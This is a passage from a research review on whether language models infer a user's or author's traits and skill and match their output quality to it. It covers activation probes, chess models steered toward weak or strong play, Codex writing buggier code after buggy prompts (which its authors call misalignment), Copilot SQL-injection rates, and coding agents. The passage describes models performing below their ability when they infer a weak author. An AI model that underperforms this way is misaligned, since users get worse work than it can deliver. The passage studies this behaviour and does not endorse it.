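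Garg's objection is much weaker here, because a classifier that had only counted words in sentences like "I'm a woman" would have learned nothing about nurses or carpenters. But the word "nurse" is itself associated with women in ordinary text, and the probe may be responding to that association even if the model has inferred nothing about the user. In OLMo2, whose training data are public, the probe's output for occupations had a correlation of 0.795 with the share of women in that data.

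The models' advice showed similar patterns. GPT-OSS recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. GPT-5 refused more than 98 percent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but gave stereotyped career advice when its stored notes on the user merely listed favorite sports. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not examine GPT-5's activations, so the evidence for that model is only behavioral.

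### Comparing activations with the model's own assumptions

A model's assumption about a user can shape its answers even when the assumption is wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares activations with "revealed beliefs", the assumptions about the user that the model's answers imply. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan, whether or not they do.

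Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce replaced the probe with a decoder, which is a copy of the model. They trained it to take in activations and answer questions in words, such as what nationality the model infers the user has. Most of the training data came from artificial exchanges in which a hidden instruction described the user, for example as someone who exercises a few times a month. They kept only the exchanges in which the model's answer reflected the description. The decoder received activations from the user's message alone, so it could not read the instruction directly.

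Their most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with users who had also filled in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, which suggests that it detects the model's assumptions, including some mistaken ones. The decoder may also recover traces of the conversation from the activations and infer the gender itself. Because it is a copy of the same model, it would tend to reach the same answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a later design that first reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, which should leave less room for the decoder to make its own inferences.

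The Harvard probes reached 94 percent for gender on role-played conversations, compared with the decoder's 61 percent on real ones. Much of the gap probably comes from how little people reveal in ordinary chats, though the models and methods also differ. Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure in ordinary chats. For example, when Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the model nearly always made the character a woman. They found suitable questions only for gender, and only in the smaller of their two models.

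### What steering adds

Choi and colleagues found that identifying a trait accurately did not guarantee control over it. A decoder that used only one middle layer of the model identified traits about as well as one that used every layer, but steering through it changed the model's writing much less. Steering through all the layers worked for most of the traits they tried.

They also steered the model without the decoder. Using messages that hint at the user's country, such as one about starting the day with kimchi stew, they identified small sets of neurons that influenced which country the model assigned to the user. When they increased the activity of a set of 14 neurons for France, the model became more likely to write "France" in an invented biography of the user. The decoder's answers shifted too, although its training had included no such intervention. *Do LLMs change their minds about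 their users and know it* reports a separate experiment in which steering towards a user's true age group made the model's stated guesses more accurate, and steering away made them less accurate.

These experiments show that altering certain directions and neurons can change what a model writes about or for a user, but not how much they matter when nobody alters them. Steering may also change the topic without changing any estimate of the user. For example, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made models guess more female first names by adding the gender direction, but a general push towards words associated with women could do the same. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen, 2025) tries to address part of this problem by measuring both how a user's traits change the activations and how changes in the activations affect the answer. It again uses conversations role-played by models.

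Even solid evidence that a chat model infers traits of its user would not show that it matches the quality of its output to the user's. In a chat, the user writes the question and the assistant writes the answer. A model that takes the user for a beginner may explain a function more simply and still write it correctly, but a base model continuing a beginner's file has to predict the beginner's next function, including any bugs. *Language Models Model Us* treats users like any other authors, but notes that chat training probably gives them a separate role.

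### How little of this concerns competence

Most of these experiments measured demographic traits. Education is the closest of these to competence, but the only evidence on it is GPT-3.5's 79 percent on dating profiles and a probe that did no better than word counts. A college degree is also a poor guide to whether the next function someone codes will work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared occupations by their share of women and their pay, which are poor measures of how well a person does the job. Choi and colleagues mention technical proficiency as a trait one could study, but their main tests covered gender, country, occupation and religion. To test whether a model represents skill, researchers need writers whose ability has been measured independently of their prose, as rating systems do for chess players.

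## Player skill inside chess models

Chess players have a measured level of ability, unlike the writers in most studies of authorship. A player's Elo rating goes up with wins and down with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 75 percent of the time. Programs called chess engines can also score each move. Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, estimates how far ahead a player is before and after a move, in hundredths of a pawn, and the drop measures how bad the move was. The chess site Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, so researchers can train a model on the moves alone and compare the skill it infers with those ratings.

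A chess player's moves contain enough information to estimate the player's skill. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates which of eight rating bands, each 200 points wide, a Lichess player belongs to. From one game, the program chose the right band only 32.2 percent of the time but came within one band of it 78.8 percent of the time. From 20 games, it chose the right band 86.2 percent of the time. One of its inputs was how probable the player's moves were according to nine models, each trained to imitate players of a different rating. These probabilities are essentially the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, with rating as the type of author.

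### A model trained on game transcripts

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict chess transcripts one character at a time. The training text was 16 million Lichess games in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, 99.8 percent of the larger model's moves were legal, and it won 64 percent of its games (counting draws as half a win) against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300. All 100 of the games that Karvonen checked had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not reproducing memorized games.

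Karvonen then trained linear probes to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for probes on an untrained network. The gap is modest because most ratings in the data lay between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess was rarely far off. An easier task was to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 percent on an untrained network of the same size.

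The untrained network serves a similar purpose to Garg's floor. It has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on the characters in the transcript, so a probe can detect some signs of skill in them. Training the network raised the probe's accuracy by 21 percentage points. A classifier trained directly on counts of moves might do better than the probe on the untrained network, but Karvonen does not report one.

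The skill probe was most accurate at the last of the larger model's 16 layers, while probes for the piece on each square were most accurate around layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and some candidate moves while separately estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate affects which move it selects in the final layers.

### Steering skill up and down

To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The result is a direction $p$, a list of 512 numbers. While the model played, Karvonen changed its activations according to

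$$x' = x + \alpha p,$$

where $x$ is the list of 512 activations at one layer, $x'$ is the list that replaces it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive $\alpha$ moves the activations towards those typical of strong players' games, and a negative $\alpha$ moves them towards those of weak players. For the larger model, the best settings were 0.1 at layers 11 to 15 to raise skill and −0.1 at layers 1 to 15 to lower it. If $\alpha$ was too large, the model wrote random characters, so Karvonen used only settings that kept more than 98 percent of moves legal. Directions taken from the probe's weights also worked, though slightly less well.

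The model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level in each condition. Some games began from the normal starting position, and others began after 20 random moves.

| Model and start of game | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
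| 25 million parameters, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In normal games, subtracting skill had a much larger effect than adding it. The drop to 11.9 percent is weak evidence on its own, because many kinds of damage would make a network lose at chess. Karvonen attributes the small gain from adding skill to the model's lack of room to improve. The average rating in the training data was 1,690, above the model's own strength, so it was probably already playing about as well as it could.

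In games with random openings, the larger model's win rate fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, and adding the skill direction recovered about half of the loss. The model was therefore capable of better play than it showed after a random opening.

### A weak player or an unfamiliar board

Karvonen's explanation is that the model inferred that the players were weak. Someone who opens with 20 random moves is unlikely to play well afterwards, so a model that predicts moves accurately should predict more bad ones. Karvonen's skill probe classed 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill. Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* compares this with GPT-3's response to nonsense. Asked how to "sporgle a morgle", GPT-3 gave instructions, perhaps because such questions on the web get playful answers more often than corrections.

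The 99.4 percent figure is less conclusive than it looks. The probe was trained on ordinary games and could output only "low" or "high", so it had to classify even very strange games as one or the other.

The model may also have played badly because the boards were unfamiliar. Extra luck from the random openings would not explain the drop, because it would pull win rates towards 50 percent, and the smaller model's fell from 49.6 to 15.7 percent. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found a similar drop in chat-trained models explicitly asked for the strongest move. The prompt described the current board but not the earlier moves. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.35 pawns per move in well-known opening positions, but 4.34 in positions reached by ten random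 moves from each player. That average counts an illegal move as a loss of 10 pawns. Its share of illegal moves rose from 2.2 to 17.0 percent, which is hard to explain as imitation of weak players, because online chess servers accept only legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar positions may have been harder.

A model with no weak players to imitate can also do worse on unusual boards. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer only on the moves that Stockfish rated best (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*). It chose Stockfish's top move on 56.3 percent of ordinary boards, but on only 30.5 percent of boards with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens. The drop was much smaller on puzzles with similarly unusual pieces, where accuracy fell from 70.5 to 67.7 percent.

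Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the loss in Karvonen's experiment, but it doesn't readily explain why a direction computed from ordinary games by strong and weak players recovered half of it. The direction may represent more than skill. Strong players' games may also have more orderly positions, so adding the direction could make the activations on a random board more like those on a familiar one. Karvonen reports no comparison with a random direction or with one based on how familiar a position is. The simplest explanation for the recovery is still that the model had inferred a weak player. Karvonen leaves open whether the other half of the loss remained because the model cannot handle such boards or because the steering was too crude.

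A model that imitates weak players can play better than they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained one transformer only on players rated up to 1000 and another only on players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, where they nearly always chose the most probable move. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would choose is often a good one, and a low temperature works like a majority vote. At higher temperatures, the models also sampled the rarer blunders and lost this advantage. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, perhaps because their moves were less varied. The quality of a model's output therefore depends on the sampling temperature as well as on any skill it has inferred.

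### A model that receives the rating

Maia-2, a chess model by Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), receives both players' ratings as input, so it does not have to infer their skill. Its developers trained it on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move that a player with a given rating would make, even if that move is a mistake. The first part of the network processes the current board without the ratings. Two transformer blocks then combine the results in a way that depends on the ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Changing the rating of the player to move changed the model's most probable move at most 22 percent of the time.

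*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) uses Maia-2 to study what happens inside a model when it imitates a weak player. One hypothesis is that the model has less knowledge available. When given a low rating, for example, its activations might no longer show that an enemy piece is attacking its queen. The other hypothesis is that the knowledge is still there but affects the choice of move differently.

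To separate the two, Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the engine's best move at some higher rating and every rating above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They also defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once. In 93.6 percent of the positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one of these concepts that the low-rating move did not.

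They then trained a separate probe for each concept and rating. Average accuracy stayed near 96 percent at every rating, and the accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point. If low ratings reduced the available knowledge, accuracy should have fallen at those ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the activations represented the concepts in much the same way at both ratings.

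The design of Maia-2 makes this result less surprising. The first part of the network processes the board without receiving the rating, and the later blocks add to its output rather than replace it. Probes should therefore still be able to detect any concept computed early, unless the later blocks remove it. Tang and colleagues had earlier probed for a harder property, Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, and their probes read it more accurately at higher ratings. They found no such trend for simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. At low ratings, the network thus seems to preserve facts about the board but may not preserve every judgment that depends on them.

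### Recovering good moves at a low rating

Knowledge that can be read from a model's activations is not necessarily usable for choosing moves, so Jiao and colleagues also tested whether they could recover good moves from the low-rating activations. They retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible move. This left the activations at each rating unchanged. They retrained the layer separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best moves as the correct answers.

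In a second method, the researchers changed the activations and left the output layer alone. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept, then amplified those features while Maia-2 chose its move. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often each version found the best move in new positions.

| Rating | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
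|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer nearly eliminated the difference between low and high ratings. The new layers might simply have learned to correct the low-rating activations they saw in training, so Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activations from the highest rating. These layers still found the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band, which suggests that the activations there contained the necessary information in nearly the same form as at the highest rating.

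Jiao and colleagues also tested each new layer on positions chosen for other concepts, to check whether it had become better at chess in general. From a rating of 1200 upwards, the new layers did worse than the original on average. They take this as a sign that each layer had learned to use one particular kind of knowledge.

The 82.8 percent could also mean that the task was easy. Each layer was trained and tested only on positions where the best move dealt with its concept. If the concept was a poorly defended enemy piece on a certain square, the layer could do well by favoring captures on that square, even though this would lead to worse moves in other positions. The result may therefore overstate how much of a strong player's judgment remains at a low rating.

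Amplifying features was a fairer test because it didn't retrain Maia-2. The researchers used the best moves to decide how many features to amplify and how strongly, but this left much less room to teach the model the answers than retraining would. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for random features, while the accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point on average. Together with the probe results, this is good evidence that many of Maia-2's low-rating blunders come from how it uses its knowledge of the board rather than from a lack of knowledge.

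This conclusion applies only to positions that Maia-2 got wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest, because Jiao and colleagues included no others. The 14.4 percent therefore does not measure Maia-2's ordinary play. In positions that it gets wrong at every rating, the knowledge may really be missing. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, not plans that take several moves.

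Maia-2 shows how a given skill level can affect a model's choices, but not how a model infers that level. Karvonen's model had to infer it, but Karvonen did not test what the model still represented about the board after a random opening. Neither study follows the whole process in one model, where bad moves in the prompt shape the model's estimate of skill and that estimate leads it to play worse even though its knowledge is intact.

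Chess also makes skill unusually easy to infer. In ordinary games, a bad move is nearly always a mistake, and weaker players make more mistakes. A bug in a code file can have causes other than low skill, such as haste or a debugging exercise.

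## Buggy code in the prompt

Researchers can measure quality matching in code fairly directly because a function either passes its tests or fails. They keep the programming task the same, change the code above it, and count how often the model's answer passes. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 with Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT models further on Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories. Codex had no chat training, so it counts as a base model here.

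### The Codex experiment

The experiment used 158 short Python problems, each with a docstring (a description of what the function should do, often with examples), a correct solution and a set of tests. For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Each prompt ended with the docstring of a problem for Codex to solve. In two of the conditions, three solved problems came before it, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. In the third condition, there were no solved problems. The researchers drew the solved problems at random from the 30 and never included the one Codex had to solve.

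The careless planet function and the list task below it come from one of the published sample prompts. The planet function's docstring gives Venus as the answer for Earth and Mercury, so the prompt contains evidence that the code is wrong. Another function in the prompt should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but because of one wrong variable name, it replaces every word with the sorted letters of the whole sentence.

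Some prompts also included an explicit instruction, in a comment just before the new task, to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

Chen and colleagues ran the test on several sizes of Codex, from a family of models with about 12 million to 12 billion parameters. They plot the pass rates but don't give exact figures. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap.

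Codex also performed significantly below its ability when the prompt had no examples. The mixture formula predicts this too. With the invented bug rates from the earlier worked example, adding three clean functions to the prompt would lower the predicted bug rate from 12.5 to 8.7 percent. But correct examples could also help just by showing what a finished answer looks like.

### Misaligned or incompetent

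Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex meets both conditions in their definition of misalignment, because it can write the better code and can tell when users want it.

The experiment supports the claim about ability well. Codex wrote fewer bugs on the same tasks when the examples in the prompt were correct, so it must have been able to do better on at least some of the tasks it failed when the examples were buggy.

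The evidence that Codex can tell what users want is much weaker. Chen and colleagues assume they could easily train Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they did not do so. They are surely right, since even a text search could find the comment. But detecting the instruction is a weak test of whether Codex knows what users want, because a model could learn to recognize a sentence without already representing anything about users' wishes.

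The small effect of the instruction is also hard to interpret. A base model treats an instruction as another line in the file it is continuing. Programmers rarely write comments asking for correct code, and a file with such a comment may well contain poor code. So Codex might continue with faulty code even if it represents the comment's meaning correctly.

None of this changes the finding that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained worse code, even though the task was the same. This is quality matching, whether or not "misaligned" is the right word for it.

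### Whether the bugs merely confused the model

The buggy prompts might also have been too unusual for Codex, as the random boards may have been for Karvonen's chess model. Codex would then be unable to write good code after such a prompt, so it would not count as misaligned. Chen and colleagues raise this objection but think it unlikely to explain much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs, such as loops that run one step too far and single-character typos. Most code with such bugs runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer.

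The reply makes severe confusion unlikely, but it rests on plausibility, not measurement. Buggy code does seem to be somewhat harder for models to predict. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that code with defects has higher entropy than correct code, which means that language models assign it lower probability. The prompts may also have been stranger than the individual bugs. Three detailed docstrings in a row, each followed by code that contradicts it, must be rare even on GitHub. Not every bug was subtle, either. In the prompt with the planet function, the third solution ends with an invalid line of Python that refers to a nonexistent variable.

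Chen and colleagues did not include a control condition that could have tested this objection. Its examples would have been correct but as surprising to the model as the buggy ones, perhaps because of odd variable names or an unusual layout. Quality should then drop by a similar amount if the cause is confusion, but by less if it is author inference. The gap grows with model size, which is some evidence against confusion because larger models generally predict code better, but it does not rule confusion out.

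The experiment also doesn't show whether Codex inferred that the programmer was careless or continued a pattern in the prompt. The bugs differed between functions, so copying a particular bug would rarely have produced a wrong answer to the new task. But Codex could have picked up the more general pattern that the functions in this file don't do what their docstrings describe.

### A bug inside the unfinished function

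In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in finished functions that the new task did not use. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead put the bug inside the function the model had to complete.

They took correct solutions and replaced one operator in each with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They then cut the solution off somewhere after the change and asked a model to write the rest. This gave 1,896 unfinished functions with one bug each. For more realistic bugs, they also used programs that people had submitted to coding contests, pairing each rejected program with the same person's corrected version. They tested four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters. The table shows the range of pass rates across the models.

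| Start of the program | Changed operators | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| Removed | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |
| Buggy | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |

These large drops mostly measure the model's failure to compensate for the bug. For example, one function should add each transaction to a bank balance and report whether the balance ever falls below zero. If the bug makes it subtract transactions instead, deposits count as withdrawals, and the natural next line, which checks whether the balance is below zero, gives the wrong result. The model could write that line exactly as an expert would and still fail the test. To pass, it would have to notice the bug and work around it, for example by checking whether the balance is above zero.

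Continuing a function that already contains a bug is harder than continuing a correct one. The task therefore differs between the two conditions, but a test of quality matching requires it to be the same.

Dinh and colleagues also looked at how the best of the four models failed. In 90 percent of cases, its most common completions were the same with the bug as without it, but they no longer worked when the bug was present. This suggests that the model wasn't matching the quality of the code above, since that should have made the new lines worse. When they had another model rewrite the most suspicious line before the completion, the pass rate rose from 3.1 to 24.9 percent, which also suggests that the faulty line caused much of the damage.

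*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in four newer models adapting existing code to a new setting. The models often overlooked bugs caused by the change of setting and copied them into their answers. Here too, a model might miss the bugs regardless of how skilled it inferred the programmer to be.

### Named authors and neighboring code

If a model infers who wrote the code in its prompt, information about the programmer should affect its output even when the code stays the same. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, came close to testing this with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on Codex. Their study was about security, so they counted how many of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable to attack and did not check whether the code otherwise worked.

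Their test file belonged to a small web application. Copilot had to complete a function that uses SQL, a database language, to remove an email address from every subscription in a database. If the program pastes the user's text straight into a database command, an attacker can type text that changes the command and use it to steal or delete data, which is called SQL injection. Pearce and colleagues asked for 25 suggestions for the original file, then made one small change at a time and asked again. They counted only valid suggestions that differed from one another, so some conditions have fewer than 25. The table shows some of their 17 conditions.

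| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names Andrey Petrov as author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce as author | 11 of 24 |
| Uses tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Asks for the task to be done "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Removes the comment describing the task | 13 of 25 |
| Reads the database login from outside the file | 8 of 25 |
| Adds another function with safe SQL | 0 of 18 |
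| Adds another function with vulnerable SQL | 17 of 18 |

Petrov is the lead author of urllib3, a popular Python library, and Pearce is the lead author of the study. Pearce and colleagues expected Petrov's name to help, because many people check popular code for security problems. The counts moved in the expected direction, but with about 25 suggestions in each condition and only one programming task, neither name had an effect that stands out clearly from the noise. Replacing spaces with tabs, which has no bearing on security, changed the count by three, while Petrov's name changed it by two. Pearce's name made a larger difference, but removing a comment made an even larger one.

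The neighboring code had a far stronger effect. None of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable when the SQL function above the task was safe, but all but one of them were when that function was vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the safety of existing SQL in a codebase best predicts whether further SQL there will be vulnerable, and that Copilot has learned this.

Author inference predicts this, since a programmer who makes this mistake once will probably make it again. But surface continuation predicts it just as well. Both functions send commands to the same database, so Copilot could have copied the way the first one builds its command without estimating anything about who wrote it.

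The database login condition separates the two explanations better. The original file contained the database password, which is bad practice. In the changed version, the program read the login details from environment variables, which are settings stored outside the code. A programmer who takes this precaution is presumably more careful in general, so author inference predicts fewer SQL injections, but the count rose from 6 to 8.

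In another of the study's tasks, the same precaution did seem to carry over to code of the same kind. Copilot had to write code that checked whether a user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 suggestions contained a password or other login details. When the file already read the login details from environment variables, only 1 of 22 did, but this change also gave Copilot ready-made variables to use. Together, these counts fit copying somewhat better than the idea that Copilot estimates how careful the programmer is in general, but they are small enough that the study could easily have missed a modest effect of author inference.

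Asking for security did not help. The count rose to 10 with the request for a secure solution, and to 12 of 25 with a comment saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability. As with the instruction to Codex, a model that continues files may treat such comments as part of the file rather than as requests.

### Bugs remembered from training

A model can also write a bug because it saw that bug in training, even when nothing in the prompt suggests a careless programmer. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models real Java code up to a line that had once contained a bug and asked them to continue. GPT-4 completed these lines correctly 12.27 percent of the time, compared with 29.85 percent for ordinary lines. On average, 44.44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the original programmer's, and for GPT-4o, 82.61 percent were.

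Lines where a programmer once went wrong may be harder than others, which would explain the lower accuracy. The identical bugs look more like memorization, but a programmer and a model could also make the same natural mistake independently. Researchers need to know what was in the training data to distinguish these explanations.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 Java bugs, each with its later fix, and searched for both versions in the Stack v2, a public collection of code that the models they tested had trained on. They found neither version for 67 percent of the pairs, both for 13 percent, only the fix for 14 percent and only the bug for 7 percent. They then gave the models the code before the buggy line and sampled five continuations.

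The models reproduced the bug far more often than the fix, even when their training data had contained only the fix. They reproduced the bug most often when the data had contained only the bug. Having seen only the fix made them only slightly more likely to write it, so memorization explains only part of the behavior. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that these bugs were natural enough that a programmer wrote them and nobody caught them at the time.

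The models' probabilities seem to contradict this. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the lowest probability that a model gave to any token in each version. This minimum was higher for the fix in 68 to 79 percent of pairs, whichever version the models had seen. The researchers suggest that a model may "know" that the fix should be more probable and still write the bug.

The measure doesn't support that conclusion. The chance that a model writes a given line when sampling is the product of the probabilities of all the line's tokens, and the lowest probability is only one factor. The fixes also tended to be longer, which usually lowers the product. On perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a line, the model StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix in 62 percent of pairs when it had seen only the fix, but in only 44 percent when it had seen only the bug. The apparent conflict between the model's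 knowledge and its output may therefore come largely from the choice of measure.

Neither study measures quality matching, because neither changes the quality of the prompt. In *Model See, Model Do?*, the same code comes before both the bug and the fix. The results show why an experiment needs to test a model on the same task after both good and bad code. Chen and colleagues did this, so bugs that Codex memorized in training cannot by themselves explain why it did worse after the buggy examples.

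### Coding agents in well-kept and badly kept repositories

There is no known repeat of the Codex experiment on current models, although Chen and colleagues published their prompts. The closest recent studies test coding agents, which are chat-trained models that can search and edit a repository (a project's collection of files) and run its tests. Unlike Codex, an agent receives the task as a request and can check its own work.

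In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories with the same behavior, one clean and one messy. They had an agent make code messier by duplicating logic, adding code that did nothing and merging small functions into large ones, or cleaner by doing roughly the reverse. The program still had to pass its tests after either change. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 attempts in total.

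The agent passed 91.3 percent of the hidden tests in the clean repositories and 92.1 percent in the messy ones. But in the clean repositories, it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. Both researchers work at SonarSource, which makes the program they used to measure cleanliness. The company would benefit from a finding that clean code matters, so the lack of any effect on correctness is more credible.

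This is evidence against one kind of quality matching. If the agent had inferred from the mess that the team was careless and written as that team would, it should have failed more tests. But the mess contained no deliberate bugs, and untidy code is weaker evidence of incompetence than code that gives wrong answers. Trivedi and Schmitt also did not measure whether the agent's own code was messier in the messy repositories, so the agent could have matched the style of the existing code while still getting the answers right.

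Other studies link the quality of code to how well models handle it, but they change the task along with the code. Borg and colleagues asked models to tidy up 5,000 working Python programs without changing what the programs did. The risk of breaking a program was 15 to 30 percent lower when its code was already healthy by a commercial measure of readability. Tangled code is harder to rearrange safely, so this does not show that the models matched its quality. Two of the researchers work at CodeScene, which sells the measure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) links the same measure to the cost of having agents review code, but does not address whether the agents' work is correct.

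*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Codex design because some of its repositories contain real bugs. The researchers collected 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, with the same tests, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Across five coding systems, each with two models, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code.

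The difference depended on whether the inherited code worked. About two thirds of the repositories that the agents had changed already failed some earlier tests. Starting from these, the agents solved the next task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task was not already solved, the agents did 2.7 percentage points better than from the developers' code, but the margin of error included zero. Like the results of Trivedi and Schmitt, this suggests that working code does little harm to an agent's later work, even when the code is untidy or another agent wrote it.

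The 7.6 points could include some quality matching, but bugs carried over from the earlier work are a simpler explanation. Of the 200 later tasks, 145 extended, changed or depended on that work, so a bug in it could make the new task fail directly. In one case, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly, failed the tests, and then reused the same faulty logic in the next task. When it started from the developers' code instead, it solved that task. This resembles the failure to repair bugs that Dinh and colleagues found more than a model lowering the quality of its code to match the prompt.

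The other 55 later tasks did not depend on the earlier changes. If agents succeeded less often on those tasks, counted separately, in repositories with inherited bugs, that would be much better evidence that current agents match the quality of the code around them. Pan and colleagues studied what makes maintenance harder, and their main comparisons combine both kinds of task.

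## Wrong examples and failed attempts in the prompt

New code often depends on the code above it, so a model's code can fail because of an earlier bug even if the model writes as well as usual. Answers to separate questions depend less on each other. After a wrong answer in the prompt, the model may repeat that particular error, for example by labeling sports news "business" because the earlier examples did, or it may get worse in general and make mistakes that the prompt never showed. As with the programmer's file, author inference predicts the general decline, but a model can repeat an error from the prompt without inferring anything about the writer.

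### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels in demonstrations hardly affected performance. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations for each dataset. In a sentiment task, for example, a demonstration is a review followed by "positive" or "negative". They compared performance with correct labels, with labels drawn at random from the task's options, and with no demonstrations.

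Random labels lowered the models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words also lowered them more, by 5 to 16 points when the researchers compared the labels' probabilities directly. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show a model the format, the allowed labels and the kind of input text, and that the model has already learned from pretraining how to match texts to labels.

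This result is only weak evidence against author inference. A model that took the labeler for incompetent should answer worse, but the experiment could hardly have detected the effect. Suppose a task has two labels, and the random examples lead a model to give 90 percent probability to an author who guesses and 10 percent to one who is right 95 percent of the time. The mixture formula then gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.545. The model is less certain, but the correct label is still the more probable one, and Min and colleagues counted only the most probable label.

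The researchers also tried labels that are always wrong, which make a better test. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 percent in classification, but in multiple-choice questions it kept 97 percent of the benefit of demonstrations. In a two-label task, labels that are always wrong amount to a rule (swap "positive" and "negative") that a model can apply to the next text. Multiple-choice questions each have their own options, so they offer no such rule. The wrong answers still show an author who gets everything wrong, and a model that inferred such an author should have done worse. But GPT-J may not have been able to tell that the answers were wrong.

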